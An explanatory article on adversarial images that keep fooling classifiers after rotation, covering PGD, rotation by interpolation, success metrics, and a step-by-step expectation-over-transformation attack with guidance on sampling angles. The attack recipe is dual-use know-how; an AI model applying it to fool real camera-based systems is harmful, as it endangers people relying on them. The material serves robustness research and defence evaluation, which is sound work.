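# Adversarial examples that survive rotation: how they are optimised and how far they generalise across angles

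## What does it mean for an adversarial example to survive rotation?

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise.

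Most of these images are fragile, and after a modest tilt the classifier often returns to the correct label. For a while, this suggested that systems working from real cameras faced little risk. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can overcome this fragility by planning for the tilt. Its method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises each alteration for its average effect over random rotations, shifts and other changes. Most of the altered images kept a false label through nearly all of these changes. However, "survives rotation" can describe results of very different strength.

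### Perturbations, budgets and the basic attack

A classifier takes an image x, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. Its label, C(x), is the class with the highest score. The attacker chooses a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and submits x + δ instead of x.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on the size of δ, and the changes it allows depend on the norm used to measure that size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest single entry (ignoring sign), so every pixel value may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by almost 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.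 Changing every value by the full amount would give a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so budgets under the two norms cannot be compared directly.

The norm is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". As Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, two images that are close in norm look alike, but an image and a slightly rotated copy also look alike even though their pixel values can differ a great deal. A rotation usually exceeds any budget small enough to be useful, so it has to be described separately from δ.

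An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's gradients and black-box if the attacker has access only to its outputs.

The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in that direction. PGD takes many small ones. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised, each step is

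xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. For ℓ∞ the projection just clips every value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1. For ℓ2, leaving the pixel limits aside, it shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is too long. A targeted attack steps the other way, down the loss for the target label.

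PGD may not find the most damaging perturbation, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This evidence is not proof, but it has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

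### Turning an image on a pixel grid

Rotating a digital image moves its pixels out of line with the grid. The rotation operator R_θ, which rotates an image by θ degrees, deals with this in three steps.

The first is inverse mapping. Sending each original pixel to its new position would leave gaps in the output, so the operator works backwards: for each pixel of the output, it computes which point of the original should land there. With coordinates (i, j) measured from the centre, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the source point (u, v) as

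u = i cos θ + j sin θ
v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

For a turn of 30 degrees, the output pixel at (10, 4) has its source at about (10.66, −1.54), which is between pixels.

The second step, interpolation, turns that in-between point into a value. The usual choice is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which a nearer pixel counts for more:

R_θ(x)[i, j] = Σ x[k, l] · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|)

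The sum runs over all original pixels (k, l), but only the four neighbours have a weight above zero. In the example, these weights are roughly 0.35 for (11, −2), 0.31 for (11, −1), 0.18 for (10, −2) and 0.16 for (10, −1).

Finally, some output pixels in the corners have a source outside the original frame. In a square image turned by 30 degrees, they make up about 15% of the area. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black. They also tried mirroring the image at its border, and found that training with one fill and testing with the other significantly reduced accuracy. The fill is therefore part of the definition of R_θ, and experiments that use different fills test slightly different rotations.

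None of the weights in the sum depends on the image. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses this fact to speed up its computations: the source points and the interpolation distances follow from the angle and the image size alone. For a fixed angle and a black fill, then, R_θ is a linear map, a large matrix with at most four non-zero entries in each row. (A fill of some other constant colour adds a fixed term, which changes nothing important.) Linearity gives

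R_θ(x + δ) = R_θ(x) + R_θ(δ)

so the classifier receives the turned image plus the turned perturbation. And because the weights are never negative and never sum to more than 1, turning δ cannot push it over its ℓ∞ budget.

Linearity also makes it easy to compute gradients through a rotation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is the gradient at the rotated image multiplied by the transpose of R_θ. Each output pixel therefore passes its gradient back to the four input pixels it was interpolated from, using the same weights. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) derives these gradients for networks that learn to straighten their own inputs. An attacker can add the same module in front of the classifier as an extra first layer and then run PGD as before.

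All this holds for one angle at a time. The rotated image is a highly nonlinear function of the angle θ, and Cohen and colleagues consider it intractable to compute the exact set of images that a range of angles produces. Successive rotations on a pixel grid also don't add up, because each one interpolates the image again. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a different result from rotating once by 30, a problem that *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) has to work around in its proofs. A careful test therefore applies each angle once, directly to the upright image.

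### The survival condition

With these pieces the requirement is short. A perturbation δ within the budget survives rotation over an angle range if, for every θ in the range,

C(R_θ(x + δ)) ≠ y, while C(R_θ(x)) = y.

In a targeted attack the first part becomes C(R_θ(x + δ)) = t, where t is the target label.

Surviving rotation is difficult mostly because the attacker must choose a single δ for the upright image before it is rotated, and does not control the angle. If the attacker could rotate the image first and then compute a new δ for that angle, this would be an ordinary attack on a rotated image. The difficulty also depends on the range of angles. Athalye and colleagues drew their two-dimensional rotations from within 22.5 degrees either side of upright, which is much less demanding than a full turn.

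The second part of the condition, that the unperturbed image keeps its label at every angle in the range, is a separate research problem. Cohen and colleagues try to prove this mathematically for networks that detect runways during an aircraft's landing. Attack papers usually check it by sampling angles, if at all.

### Three questions that sound alike

Rotation alone can often fool a model, which is a separate matter from whether a perturbation survives rotation. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) shows a baseline model labelling a rotated but unperturbed milk can as a cocktail shaker. An attack that only rotates or shifts the image is called a spatial attack. Engstrom and colleagues found that their standard CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 92.62% of upright test images and on 75.36% after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees. When the attacker could try 31 angles on each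 image and keep the most harmful, accuracy fell to 24.71%.

The evidence mostly suggests that a model's tolerance of rotation, whether from training or design, has little to do with its resistance to perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 models against ℓ∞ perturbations brought no gain against rotation (20.98% accuracy at the most harmful angle, against 24.71% for the standard model). In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that networks whose internal features rotate with the input were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks, but this result does not carry over to pixel perturbations. A rotation-equivariant quantum model in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) still needed adversarial training or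 a change to its features to better resist small ℓ∞ perturbations, though a quantum model is a rather special case.

A classifier's tolerance of rotation can help the attacker. If a classifier were perfectly rotation-invariant, C(R_θ(x + δ)) would equal C(x + δ) at every angle θ, so any perturbation that worked on the upright image would survive every rotation. Real classifiers are only approximately invariant, but a model's ability to handle tilted images does not by itself make it safer from tilted adversarial examples.

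### Counting successes

Experiments test a finite set of angles on a finite set of images, and there are at least three ways to summarise the results as one number.

| Measure | What it counts | Baseline without δ |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | Share of all image–angle pairs with a wrong label | The same share for the unperturbed turned images |
| Success at the worst angle | Share of images with a wrong label, at the angle where that share is lowest | The share at that same angle |
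| Joint success | Share of images with a wrong label at every tested angle | Share of images with a wrong label at every tested angle |

A targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs the target label, rather than any wrong label. On any one set of results, the joint success rate is at most the success rate at the worst angle, which is at most the average across angles.

Average, worst-angle and joint success rates can differ widely. For example, if ten images are each tested at ten angles, and each image's perturbation fails at only one angle, a different one for each image, then the average and worst-angle success rates are both 90%. Joint success is zero because no perturbation succeeds at every angle. If all ten perturbations fail at the same angle instead, the average is still 90%, but worst-angle and joint success are both zero.

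Published results show the same pattern in milder form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbations meant to work on an image and five altered copies of it: two flips, a brightness change, a gamma correction and a crop. On one classifier, perturbations optimised for average performance across the six versions succeeded 85.05% of the time on average. The rate was about 78% on the hardest copy, the horizontal flip, and only 55.88% of the perturbations worked on all six versions of their image. The experiment did not include rotations by arbitrary angles, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

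Some papers publish a curve of success rate against rotation angle. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) rotates adversarial examples through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees and records the success rate at each step for six models. The lowest point of such a curve is the success rate at the worst tested angle. The curve does not give joint success, because it does not record which images failed at which angles.

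"Worst" can mislead in this literature because it has two opposite meanings. For a perturbation, the worst angle is the one where the classifier recovers. For a spatial attack, it is the angle that most harms the classifier, and one such angle per image is enough for the attack to succeed. The 24.71% from Engstrom and colleagues is a worst case in the second sense.

Their figures also show why every measure needs the unperturbed turned image as its baseline. The classifier's accuracy is 75.36% after a random turn, so an untargeted attack tested on the same images and angles could report an average success rate of nearly 25% with δ set to zero. This affects targeted attacks much less, because the classifier rarely gives a turned image one particular wrong label by chance. In the two-dimensional experiment of Athalye and colleagues, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 random transformations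 each, unperturbed images received the target label 0.01% of the time and perturbed ones 96.4%. But the unperturbed images kept their true label only 70.0% of the time, so an untargeted count on the same data would have had a baseline of 30%.

One remedy is to report the baseline next to the success rate. A stricter one is to count only the cases where the classifier labels R_θ(x) correctly, as the survival condition requires. For joint success, this excludes many images, because the classifier must label the unperturbed image correctly at every tested angle. For the standard CIFAR-10 model of Engstrom and colleagues, over 30 degrees either way, only the same 24.71% of the test set qualifies. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raises the figure to 76.33%, so a model trained this way is much better for testing whether the perturbation, rather than the rotation, causes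 the wrong label.

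## Why do ordinary adversarial examples fail when the image is rotated?

PGD and similar attacks optimise the perturbation δ to fool the classifier only at 0 degrees. The perturbation rarely works at other angles because the classifier is sensitive to a different pattern once the image has turned, and because interpolation smooths away part of δ.

### A pattern matched to one gradient

For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

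L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L(x, y) · δ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the δ that raises this sum most has every entry at +ε or −ε, with the same sign as the matching gradient entry. Each pixel value then pushes the loss up slightly, and the pushes add up.

The match between the signs of δ and those of the gradient matters far more than the size of δ. If the signs of δ were random, most of its effects on the loss would cancel. For a gradient with n entries of similar size, a matched δ raises the loss about √n times as much as a random δ typically changes it. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 390 for a 224×224 colour photograph.

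After a rotation, the approximation becomes

L(R_θ(x + δ), y) ≈ L(R_θ(x), y) + ∇L(R_θ(x), y) · R_θ(δ)

The attacker matched the perturbation δ to the gradient at the original image x. After rotation, the perturbation's effect depends on how well the rotated δ matches the gradient at the rotated image. In a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the weights stay in place while δ rotates, so most of the match would disappear. In an exactly rotation-invariant classifier, the gradient would rotate with the image and the match would remain. Real networks are somewhere between these two cases.

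Rotation weakens the perturbation's effect, and the correct label returns once that effect is too small to overcome the classifier's preference for that label on the clean rotated image. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes therefore leaves no margin for this loss. A perturbation with twice the effect it needs can lose up to half of it and still keep the image misclassified.

Luo, Boix and colleagues gave an early version of this account in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) and tested it with crops rather than rotations. They treated a network as roughly linear near an image of an object it recognises, so that its score is the sum of a part from the clean image and a part from the perturbation δ. Training teaches a network to recognise objects that have moved or changed size, but they proposed that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations,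 which look nothing like objects. A crop should then shrink the part from δ and leave the clean part almost intact.

Their results on ImageNet photographs fit this well. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-scoring labels) of 78.4% on clean images and 0.5% on perturbed ones. Cropping the perturbed images to the object and resizing them raised this to 78.0%. Removing the background could have helped by itself, so they also attacked images that already showed only the object, and then shifted the frame slightly. The shift raised AlexNet's accuracy from 1.8% to 76.8%. It kept the object at the same scale, so smoothing from resizing probably explains little of the recovery.

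These figures exaggerate the fragility because the attack used the smallest perturbation it could find for each image. With perturbations of a fixed, barely visible size, cropping raised accuracy by only 30 to 40 percentage points. Luo and colleagues also found that δ had to be five to eight times larger to fool the network again after the crop. If the network is close to linear over that range, the crop removed roughly 80% to 88% of the effect. The remaining effect is still far larger than a random pattern would produce.

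Cropping gave no lasting protection against an attacker who expected it. A perturbation computed for the cropped image worked on that crop, and only a different crop undid it. Little protection may remain when the cropping is part of the model under attack. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) builds a similar selection of image regions into a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Under PGD, the standard small model classified 1.0% of images correctly. The best of nine small models with region selection reached 9.4%, and the other eight stayed below 4%.

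### What interpolation does to fine detail

When an image is rotated by 1 degree, a pixel 100 pixels from the centre moves about 1.75 pixels (100 times the angle in radians, 0.01745). Such distances are rarely whole numbers, so nearly every pixel in the rotated image is a blend of neighbouring pixels in the original. Blending changes most parts of a photograph little because neighbouring pixels are similar, but it weakens the perturbation δ, where neighbouring values often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

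Suppose that one row of δ reads +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε, and that the rotation shifts this row by half a pixel. Linear interpolation then averages each pair of neighbours, and every average is zero. If the row instead reads +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε, a pattern that repeats every four pixels, the averages are +ε, 0, −ε, 0. Its root-mean-square strength (the square root of the average squared value) falls to 0.71 of what it was. Wider stripes lose less:

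| Width of each stripe in δ | Strength left after a half-pixel shift | Strength left on average over all shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 | 0.58 |
| 2 pixels | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 4 pixels | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 8 pixels | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last column is the better guide to rotation because rotation shifts different parts of the image by different amounts. A 1-degree turn causes no sideways shift on the middle row, a shift of half a pixel about 29 rows away, and a shift of a whole pixel about 57 rows away. Vertical stripes one pixel wide would vanish in some bands of the image and stay almost unchanged in others.

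Once the shifts span at least one pixel, rotating the image further does not increase the average smoothing. Interpolation can therefore help explain a sudden loss within the first degree or so, but not a decline that continues from 10 degrees to 40. It also does not usually destroy δ. A perturbation of independent random signs keeps about two-thirds of its strength on average, so an attack that is comfortably stronger than necessary should survive the smoothing if it stays aligned with the gradient.

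Even a slight change to the image can make an adversarial example fail. In the OpenAI post *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) responded to a claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because their cameras see objects from many distances and angles. He began with a photograph of a tabby cat, perturbed so that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the perturbed image by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label.

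Inception v3 normally takes images of 299×299 pixels, so this zoom moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by only about 0.3 pixels. With linear interpolation, a perturbation of random signs would keep about three-quarters of its strength. The attack probably fooled the classifier by only a small margin, or depended heavily on very fine detail. The example shows that an ordinary attack can be this fragile, but one cat image isn't enough to estimate how many are.

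### Why every attack would survive on an invariant classifier

At the opposite extreme, a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier gives R_θ(x + δ) the same scores as x + δ, so every attack that works on the upright image survives rotation, regardless of the size of δ or how it was found.

The gradients give the same answer. For such a classifier, L(R_θ(z), y) = L(z, y) for every image z, and differentiating both sides at z = x gives

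R_θᵀ ∇L(R_θ(x), y) = ∇L(x, y)

where R_θᵀ is the transpose of the rotation matrix. It follows that ∇L(R_θ(x), y) · R_θ(δ) equals ∇L(x, y) · δ, so δ has the same first-order effect at every angle. Interpolation makes no difference here. An exactly invariant classifier gives an image the same scores before and after the smoothing, so it cannot be relying on any pattern that the smoothing erases.

An ordinary adversarial example can fail under rotation only if rotating the image changes the model's output. This happens either because the model responds differently to different orientations or because resampling removes detail that the model uses. A model could therefore be invariant to ideal rotations of a continuous picture and still change its output when an image on a pixel grid is rotated.

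In *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) make this argument for transformations that only rearrange pixels, such as a quarter turn of a square image. If a classifier is invariant to the turn, the PGD perturbations of an image and of its turned copy correspond one to one, and an attack fools the classifier equally often on the original and turned images. They add that the relationship becomes subtle when a classifier keeps its label on most images but not all, as real classifiers do.

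*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result for equivariant networks, whose features turn with the input. If rotation preserves the length of an image's vector of pixel values, the gradient of the gap between two class scores has the same length at the upright image and at every rotated copy, so the network is equally sensitive at each of those angles. On a pixel grid, the result is exact only for quarter turns, because bilinear rotation by other angles weakens fine patterns and so does not preserve length.

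Quarter turns also help test the two explanations because they involve no interpolation, so if an attack fails after a turn of exactly 90 degrees, smoothing cannot be the cause. *What DINO saw* (2026) measured the effect of quarter turns on clean images. It turned each image by 90 degrees, extracted features with DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, turned the features back, and used them to mark out the objects. The overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456, while shifting the image sideways with wrap-around had almost no effect (0.760). So this model is far from rotation-invariant even when the rotation preserves every pixel value.

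One likely cause is positional encoding, which a transformer adds to each patch to record its place in the image. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) identifies it as the reason exact rotation equivariance is hard to achieve in transformers. But it can't be the only cause, because in *What DINO saw* the variant labelled NoPE, the usual abbreviation for "no positional encoding", fell just as steeply, from 0.757 to 0.436. The weights that process the pixels inside each patch may also matter, since training on mostly upright photographs doesn't require them to respond the same way to every orientation.

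Perturbations may also be more fragile under rotation when the model splits the image into patches, as vision transformers do. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that PGD perturbations for these models visibly align with the patch boundaries. Rotating a 224×224 image by 1 degree moves its edges by about 2 pixels, so the blocks in δ would no longer line up with the patches there. The experiment did not rotate the perturbations, so this is an inference from their shape. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, concludes that vision transformers remain as vulnerable to adversarial attacks overall as convolutional networks, although they fail in different ways.

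### How far the image has to turn

A very small rotation can be enough to make an adversarial photograph fail. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) looked for the angle at which adversarial images stop working and found that they already failed at 1 degree in either direction. In its illustration, a classifier labels the perturbed image a tennis ball with 76% confidence and the rotated version a Labrador retriever with 45%.

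However, not all adversarial examples show this effect. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) found that a turn of 0.5 degrees changed the confidence in the correct label much more for adversarial images than for clean ones. In a test on 2,000 new images, a detector based on this difference caught 79.3% of the adversarial images after 60 rounds of small rotations and correctly passed 97% of the clean ones. It missed about a fifth of the adversarial images because their response to rotation was not distinctive enough.

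Handwritten digits needed much larger rotations to restore the correct label. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a set of 28×28 digit images. They applied the fast gradient sign method in 20 steps of 0.01, so each pixel could change by up to a fifth of its full range. They perturbed ten images of a 1 so that the network classified them as an 8, and ten images of a 6 so that it classified them as a 9. They then rotated each image by up to 90 degrees, looking for the angle that best restored the correct label.

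In one case, the network's confidence that the digit was a 1 fell from 99.9% to 0.22% after the attack, then rose to 99.3% when the image was rotated by 39 degrees. For nine of the ten 1s listed in the results, the best angle restored the confidence to at least 90%. The tenth reached only 48.7%, compared with 92.0% before the attack. The best angles ranged from 10 to 38 degrees.

The larger angles make sense because the perturbations were strong and, on such a small image, a 1-degree turn moves even the corner pixels by only about a third of a pixel. Dang and Matsui used the correct label to choose the best angle for each image, so their result shows that these attacks don't succeed at every angle tested, but it doesn't establish their average success rate across those angles.

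They also explain the failure using gradients, arguing that the gradient of the network's outputs is the same for every image with the same label. If that were true, a rotated 1 would have the same gradient as an upright 1, and the rotated δ would no longer match that gradient, as in the linear classifier. The claim is too strong for a real network, because different images activate different units even when they have the same label.

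More recent work supports both explanations but doesn't measure how much each contributes. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) finds that rotating attacked images before they reach ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, improves robustness at all four perturbation budgets it tests, from 1/255 to 8/255. Whether rotation works as a defence against an attacker who expects it is a separate question. The paper's main method uses shifts instead of rotations, because convolutional filters are not rotation-equivariant and rotation requires interpolation, which can introduce artefacts.

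There is some evidence that a small rotation can make adversarial examples more effective. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* tested whether adversarial examples made on one model also fool models the attacker has not seen. A 1-degree turn made them more successful on a set of images from a 2017 competition, but not on the other image sets. The paper suggests that the gain may come from fluctuating patterns in the networks' early layers. The gain is also consistent with the gradient account, because a perturbation made on one model is poorly matched to another to begin with, so a small turn can improve the match as well as worsen it. The paper also suggests that turns of 210 to 240 degrees could help even more, but at such angles many classifiers make mistakes on unperturbed images too, so a higher success rate may have little to do with δ.

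Perturbations do not have to be fragile, however. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) made single perturbations that each produced three different target labels, depending on how much the image was resized. They did not test rotation. On 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ResNet-50 gave the intended label 87% of the time at around half size, 99% at around full size and nearly 100% at around one and a half times full size. For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, the rates were between 69% and 76%. If the attacker includes two transformations in the search, the effect of δ under one evidently puts little limit on its effect under the other.

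Smoothing does not always stop an attack either. Tan and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with three strengths of blur. The strongest averages over a 5×5 block of pixels, whereas bilinear interpolation blends only a 2×2 block, yet ResNet-50 still gave the target label 98.9% of the time.

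## How does optimising over many angles work?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises a single perturbation, δ, over many random rotations. At each step, the attacker rotates the current image by several random angles, computes how changing δ would affect the loss at each angle, and adjusts δ in the direction that helps most on average. The attacker adds the final δ once, to the upright image.

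### The objective

Let D be the distribution of angles that the attacker chooses, for example every angle within 22.5 degrees of upright with equal probability. A targeted attack with target label t then solves

maximise over δ: E_{θ∼D} [ log P(t | R_θ(x + δ)) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where P(t | ·) is the probability that the classifier gives to label t, and E is the average over D. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss, E[ L(R_θ(x + δ), y) ], instead. Ordinary PGD is the special case in which D contains only 0 degrees.

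The logarithm makes a single bad angle expensive. Suppose the target label has a probability of 0.99 at nine angles and 0.01 at a tenth. The average probability is 0.89, the same as if it were 0.89 at all ten. But the average of −log P is 0.47 in the first case and only 0.11 in the second, so a targeted search works hardest on the angles where it is still failing. In an untargeted search with the same kind of loss, the effect runs the other way. The loss keeps growing at angles where the classifier is already wrong, and it is almost flat at angles where the classifier is very sure of the correct label. (Aiming directly at the worst angle is a different objective.)

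In their own formulation, Athalye and colleagues limit how different the image looks after the transformation, rather than the size of δ itself. For rotation, their constraint is

E_{θ∼D} [ d(R_θ(x + δ), R_θ(x)) ] < ε

where d is a measure of perceived distance. With rotation alone this changes little, because the difference between the two turned images is R_θ(δ), which is about as large as δ or somewhat smaller. The constraint matters more for 3D objects, where each view shows only part of the altered surface.

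To solve the problem, they replace the hard limit with a price, a standard technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. Writing x′ for x + δ, the attacker solves

minimise over x′: E_{θ∼D} [ −log P(t | R_θ(x′)) + λ ‖LAB(R_θ(x′)) − LAB(R_θ(x))‖² ]

LAB converts an image to a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour, where straight-line distance roughly matches the difference a person perceives. λ sets how heavily the sum penalises visible changes, so a larger λ gives a fainter but less effective perturbation. The attacker runs gradient descent on this sum and clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 1.

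This avoids a complicated projection, and the same sampled transformations can be used for both terms. But the attacker doesn't fix the size of δ in advance, and it varies from image to image, so the results are harder to compare with those of attacks that use a fixed ε.

### One step by hand

The attacker cannot compute the average over every angle in a range, but can estimate its gradient. The choice of D does not depend on δ, so the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses this identity to attack classifiers that transform their inputs at random, and draws new samples at every descent step. For rotation, an untargeted step goes as follows:

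1. Draw n angles θ₁, …, θₙ from D.
2. Rotate the current image x + δ by each angle, starting from the upright version every time.
3. Run the classifier on the n rotated images and compute the loss for each.
4. Compute the gradient at each rotated image and multiply it by the transpose of R_θᵢ, which carries it back to the upright pixel grid.
5. Average the n results: ḡ = (1/n) Σ R_θᵢᵀ ∇L(R_θᵢ(x + δ), y).
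6. Add α · sign(ḡ) to δ, then clip δ to the budget and x + δ to the range 0 to 1.

Step 4 makes the gradients from different angles comparable. A pixel of the upright image lands in a different place at each angle, and the attacker needs to know how changing that pixel would affect the result at every angle. *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes this step as applying the inverse transformation to the gradient. On a pixel grid, this inverse is approximate except for quarter turns.

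Take one pixel value and three angles: 0, 20 and −20 degrees. Suppose that the gradients, once carried back, are +0.9, −0.5 and −0.7. Raising this value would increase the loss on the upright image and reduce it on the two turned ones. An attack on the upright image alone would therefore raise it. The mean of the three is

(0.9 − 0.5 − 0.7) / 3 = −0.1

so EOT lowers it. For a small step α, this costs the attacker 0.9α of loss at 0 degrees and gains 0.5α and 0.7α at the other two angles, an average gain of 0.1α. If α is 2/255, the value falls by 2 on the usual 0–255 scale. It would fall by the same amount if the mean were −0.8, because the sign discards the size.

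When a pixel value has gradients of +0.4, +0.5 and +0.3, the angles agree and both attacks raise it. Values like this produce most of the effect of a perturbation that survives rotation. Where the angles conflict, the attacker gains little from either raising or lowering the value, so with the same perturbation budget, the attack usually has less effect at each angle than an upright-only attack has at 0 degrees.

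### Which angles to draw

The attacker has to choose the range of angles before optimising. Athalye and colleagues stress that EOT does not guarantee an example will stay adversarial outside the chosen distribution, and that a broader distribution generally needs a larger perturbation. No perturbation can survive some transformations, such as replacing every pixel with a random value.

Attackers often sample more transformed views per step as they widen the range of angles. *AdvScene* (2026) tests adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns placed in a scene rather than faint changes to a whole image. Its weakest setting uses four views per step with rotations of up to 5 degrees, its default uses eight views and up to 20 degrees, and its strongest uses sixteen views and up to 30 degrees. Other transformations, such as shifts and changes of brightness, also grow with each setting,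 so these figures don't show how many samples rotation alone requires.

Attacks usually sample angles uniformly within the range, which gives every angle equal weight. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, has an *expectation over transformation* module that by default draws angles uniformly from within 45 degrees of upright. The module's PyTorch version also accepts a fixed list of angles.

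Using a fixed list of angles removes sampling noise, because the attacker computes the loss at the same angles every time, but δ may work at the listed angles and fail between them. Athalye and colleagues found this with zoom instead of rotation in an early version of their paper. They tried to make Inception v3 label a tabby cat as an oil filter at every magnification from 1 to 5, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. When they optimised over five fixed magnifications (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5), the image worked at those five but not at other points in the range. When they drew magnifications at random from the whole range, the image worked throughout.

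The same risk applies to angles, especially since some ordinary adversarial examples fail after a rotation of one degree. Drawing new random angles at every step avoids it. With ten draws per step and 300 steps, the attacker samples 3,000 angles, an average of one every 0.03 degrees over a 90-degree range. The attacker can also split the range into n equal slices and draw one random angle from each. This keeps the average unbiased, usually reduces its noise, and prevents all the angles in a step from falling on one side of the range.

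### Sampling noise and what it costs to reduce

The average gradient depends on which angles are sampled. If the gradient for one pixel value has a standard deviation of σ across the range of angles, the average over n independently drawn angles typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√n. Computation grows in proportion to n, because each angle needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much computation.

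The three gradients in the worked example have a standard deviation of about 0.87. Suppose that this and the mean of −0.1 hold for the whole range, and that the gradients are roughly normally distributed. The attacker would then step in the correct direction this often:

| Angles per step | Typical error in the mean | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 58% |
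| 10 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.14 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 98% |

A wrong sign hardly matters for a pixel value whose mean gradient is this small. With the same spread and a mean of −0.5, ten angles give the correct sign about 96% of the time. The errors also partly cancel over the run. If the sign is correct 64% of the time, an attacker who takes 300 steps makes about 85 more steps in the correct direction than in the wrong one, provided the true gradient doesn't change much along the way.

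Published tests mostly support using small samples. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten samples per step after finding no significant gain from more. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks were substantially more successful with five samples than with one. Increasing the number to ten added little and took much longer to run, because the samples no longer fit in memory together.

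However, the point at which more samples stop helping depends on the attack. *DRIFT* (2025) measured a defended classifier's accuracy against attacks that used 5, 10 or 20 samples. At a budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by 5.82 percentage points, of which only 1.06 came from the increase from 10 to 20. At 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points, of which 6.34 came from that last increase. An attacker with a large budget who stops at ten samples may therefore underestimate the attack's strength. All these experiments averaged over randomness in a defence rather than over angles, so they are only a rough guide for rotation.

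A fixed amount of computation can be spent on more angles per step or on more steps. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) starts from a known result for smooth, convex problems that after T steps of gradient descent with noise σ, the remaining error is of the order of 1/T + σ/√T. Averaging n angles per step turns the second term into σ/√(nT), which depends only on the total number of rotated images. Extra steps also shrink the first term, so in theory it is better to take many steps with few angles each. Real networks are not convex, and the result does not cover steps that use only the sign of the gradient, so it is a reason to try few angles per step but does not guarantee that this will work better.

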